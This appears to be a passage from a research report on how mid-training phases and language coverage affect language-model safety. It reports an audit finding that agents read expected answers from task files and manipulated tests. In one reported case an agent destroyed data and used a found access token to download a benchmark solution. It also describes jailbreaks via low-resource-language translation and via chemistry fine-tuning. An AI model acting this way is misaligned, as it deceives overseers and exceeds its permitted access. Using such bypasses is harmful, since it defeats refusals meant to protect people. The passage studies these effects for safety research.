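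It did check the released model for reward hacking, which means passing a test without solving the task as intended. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed 500 successful attempts and flagged 24 of them (4.8%), across 10 of the 89 tasks. Counting these as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. In eight cases the agent read the expected answer in the task's own files, and in two it manipulated the test. In another case, the agent destroyed the data it was meant to recover, found an access token on the machine, and used the token to find and download the benchmark's solution from GitHub.

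The audit doesn't show where this behaviour came from, because reinforcement learning also rewards a model for passing tests and the institute audited only the final model. Other researchers could run the same audit on the institute's checkpoints from earlier stages. If the rate of cheating was already high before reinforcement learning, the mid-training data would be the more likely source, although only a second model trained without the agent data could confirm this. The audit also covered only successful attempts, so it would have missed any cheating that failed.

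### Technical phases and other languages

None of these experiments isolates how a phase heavy in science, mathematics or code affects a model's conduct. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning finished models, where harmless technical text can evidently weaken refusals if nothing reinforces them. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of direct jailbreak attempts rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

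Mid-training comes before post-training, however, so developers can teach refusals afterwards, and the finished model may not show the same damage. Reports on large runs don't establish whether it does. NVIDIA added questions about moral scenarios to Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data, but its reported experiments measured benchmark scores, not conduct. A direct test would mid-train copies of one checkpoint on data with different shares of technical text, give them the same post-training, and compare their behavior in agent tasks.

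The evidence on languages is older and narrower. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that translating harmful requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu, could bypass GPT-4's refusals. This was likely because the model had learned enough of these languages to understand a request but had seen few examples of refusing one in them. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how much refusals differ between languages today.

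Newer safety tests often don't measure safety in languages other than English. The main chat suite for K2-Horizon has 88 tasks, all in English, and Tice and colleagues trained their models only in English. The Institute of Foundation Models did test harmful requests involving people and institutions in the United Arab Emirates. Its flagship refused 99.5% of them, compared with 96.0% for both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The institute thinks those two models missed the harm in some requests because they lacked regional context. This test measures local knowledge, and a model that passes it in English could still fail in another language, such as Zulu.

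None of these experiments vary the multilingual share of a phase and measure safety in each language. Adding text in a language could help a model recognise harmful requests in that language, but it could also make the model's harmful answers more fluent. To find out which effect is stronger, a developer could train models on different amounts of Swahili, add translated safety documents to the training data for half of them, and test them all on the same harmful requests in Swahili and English.
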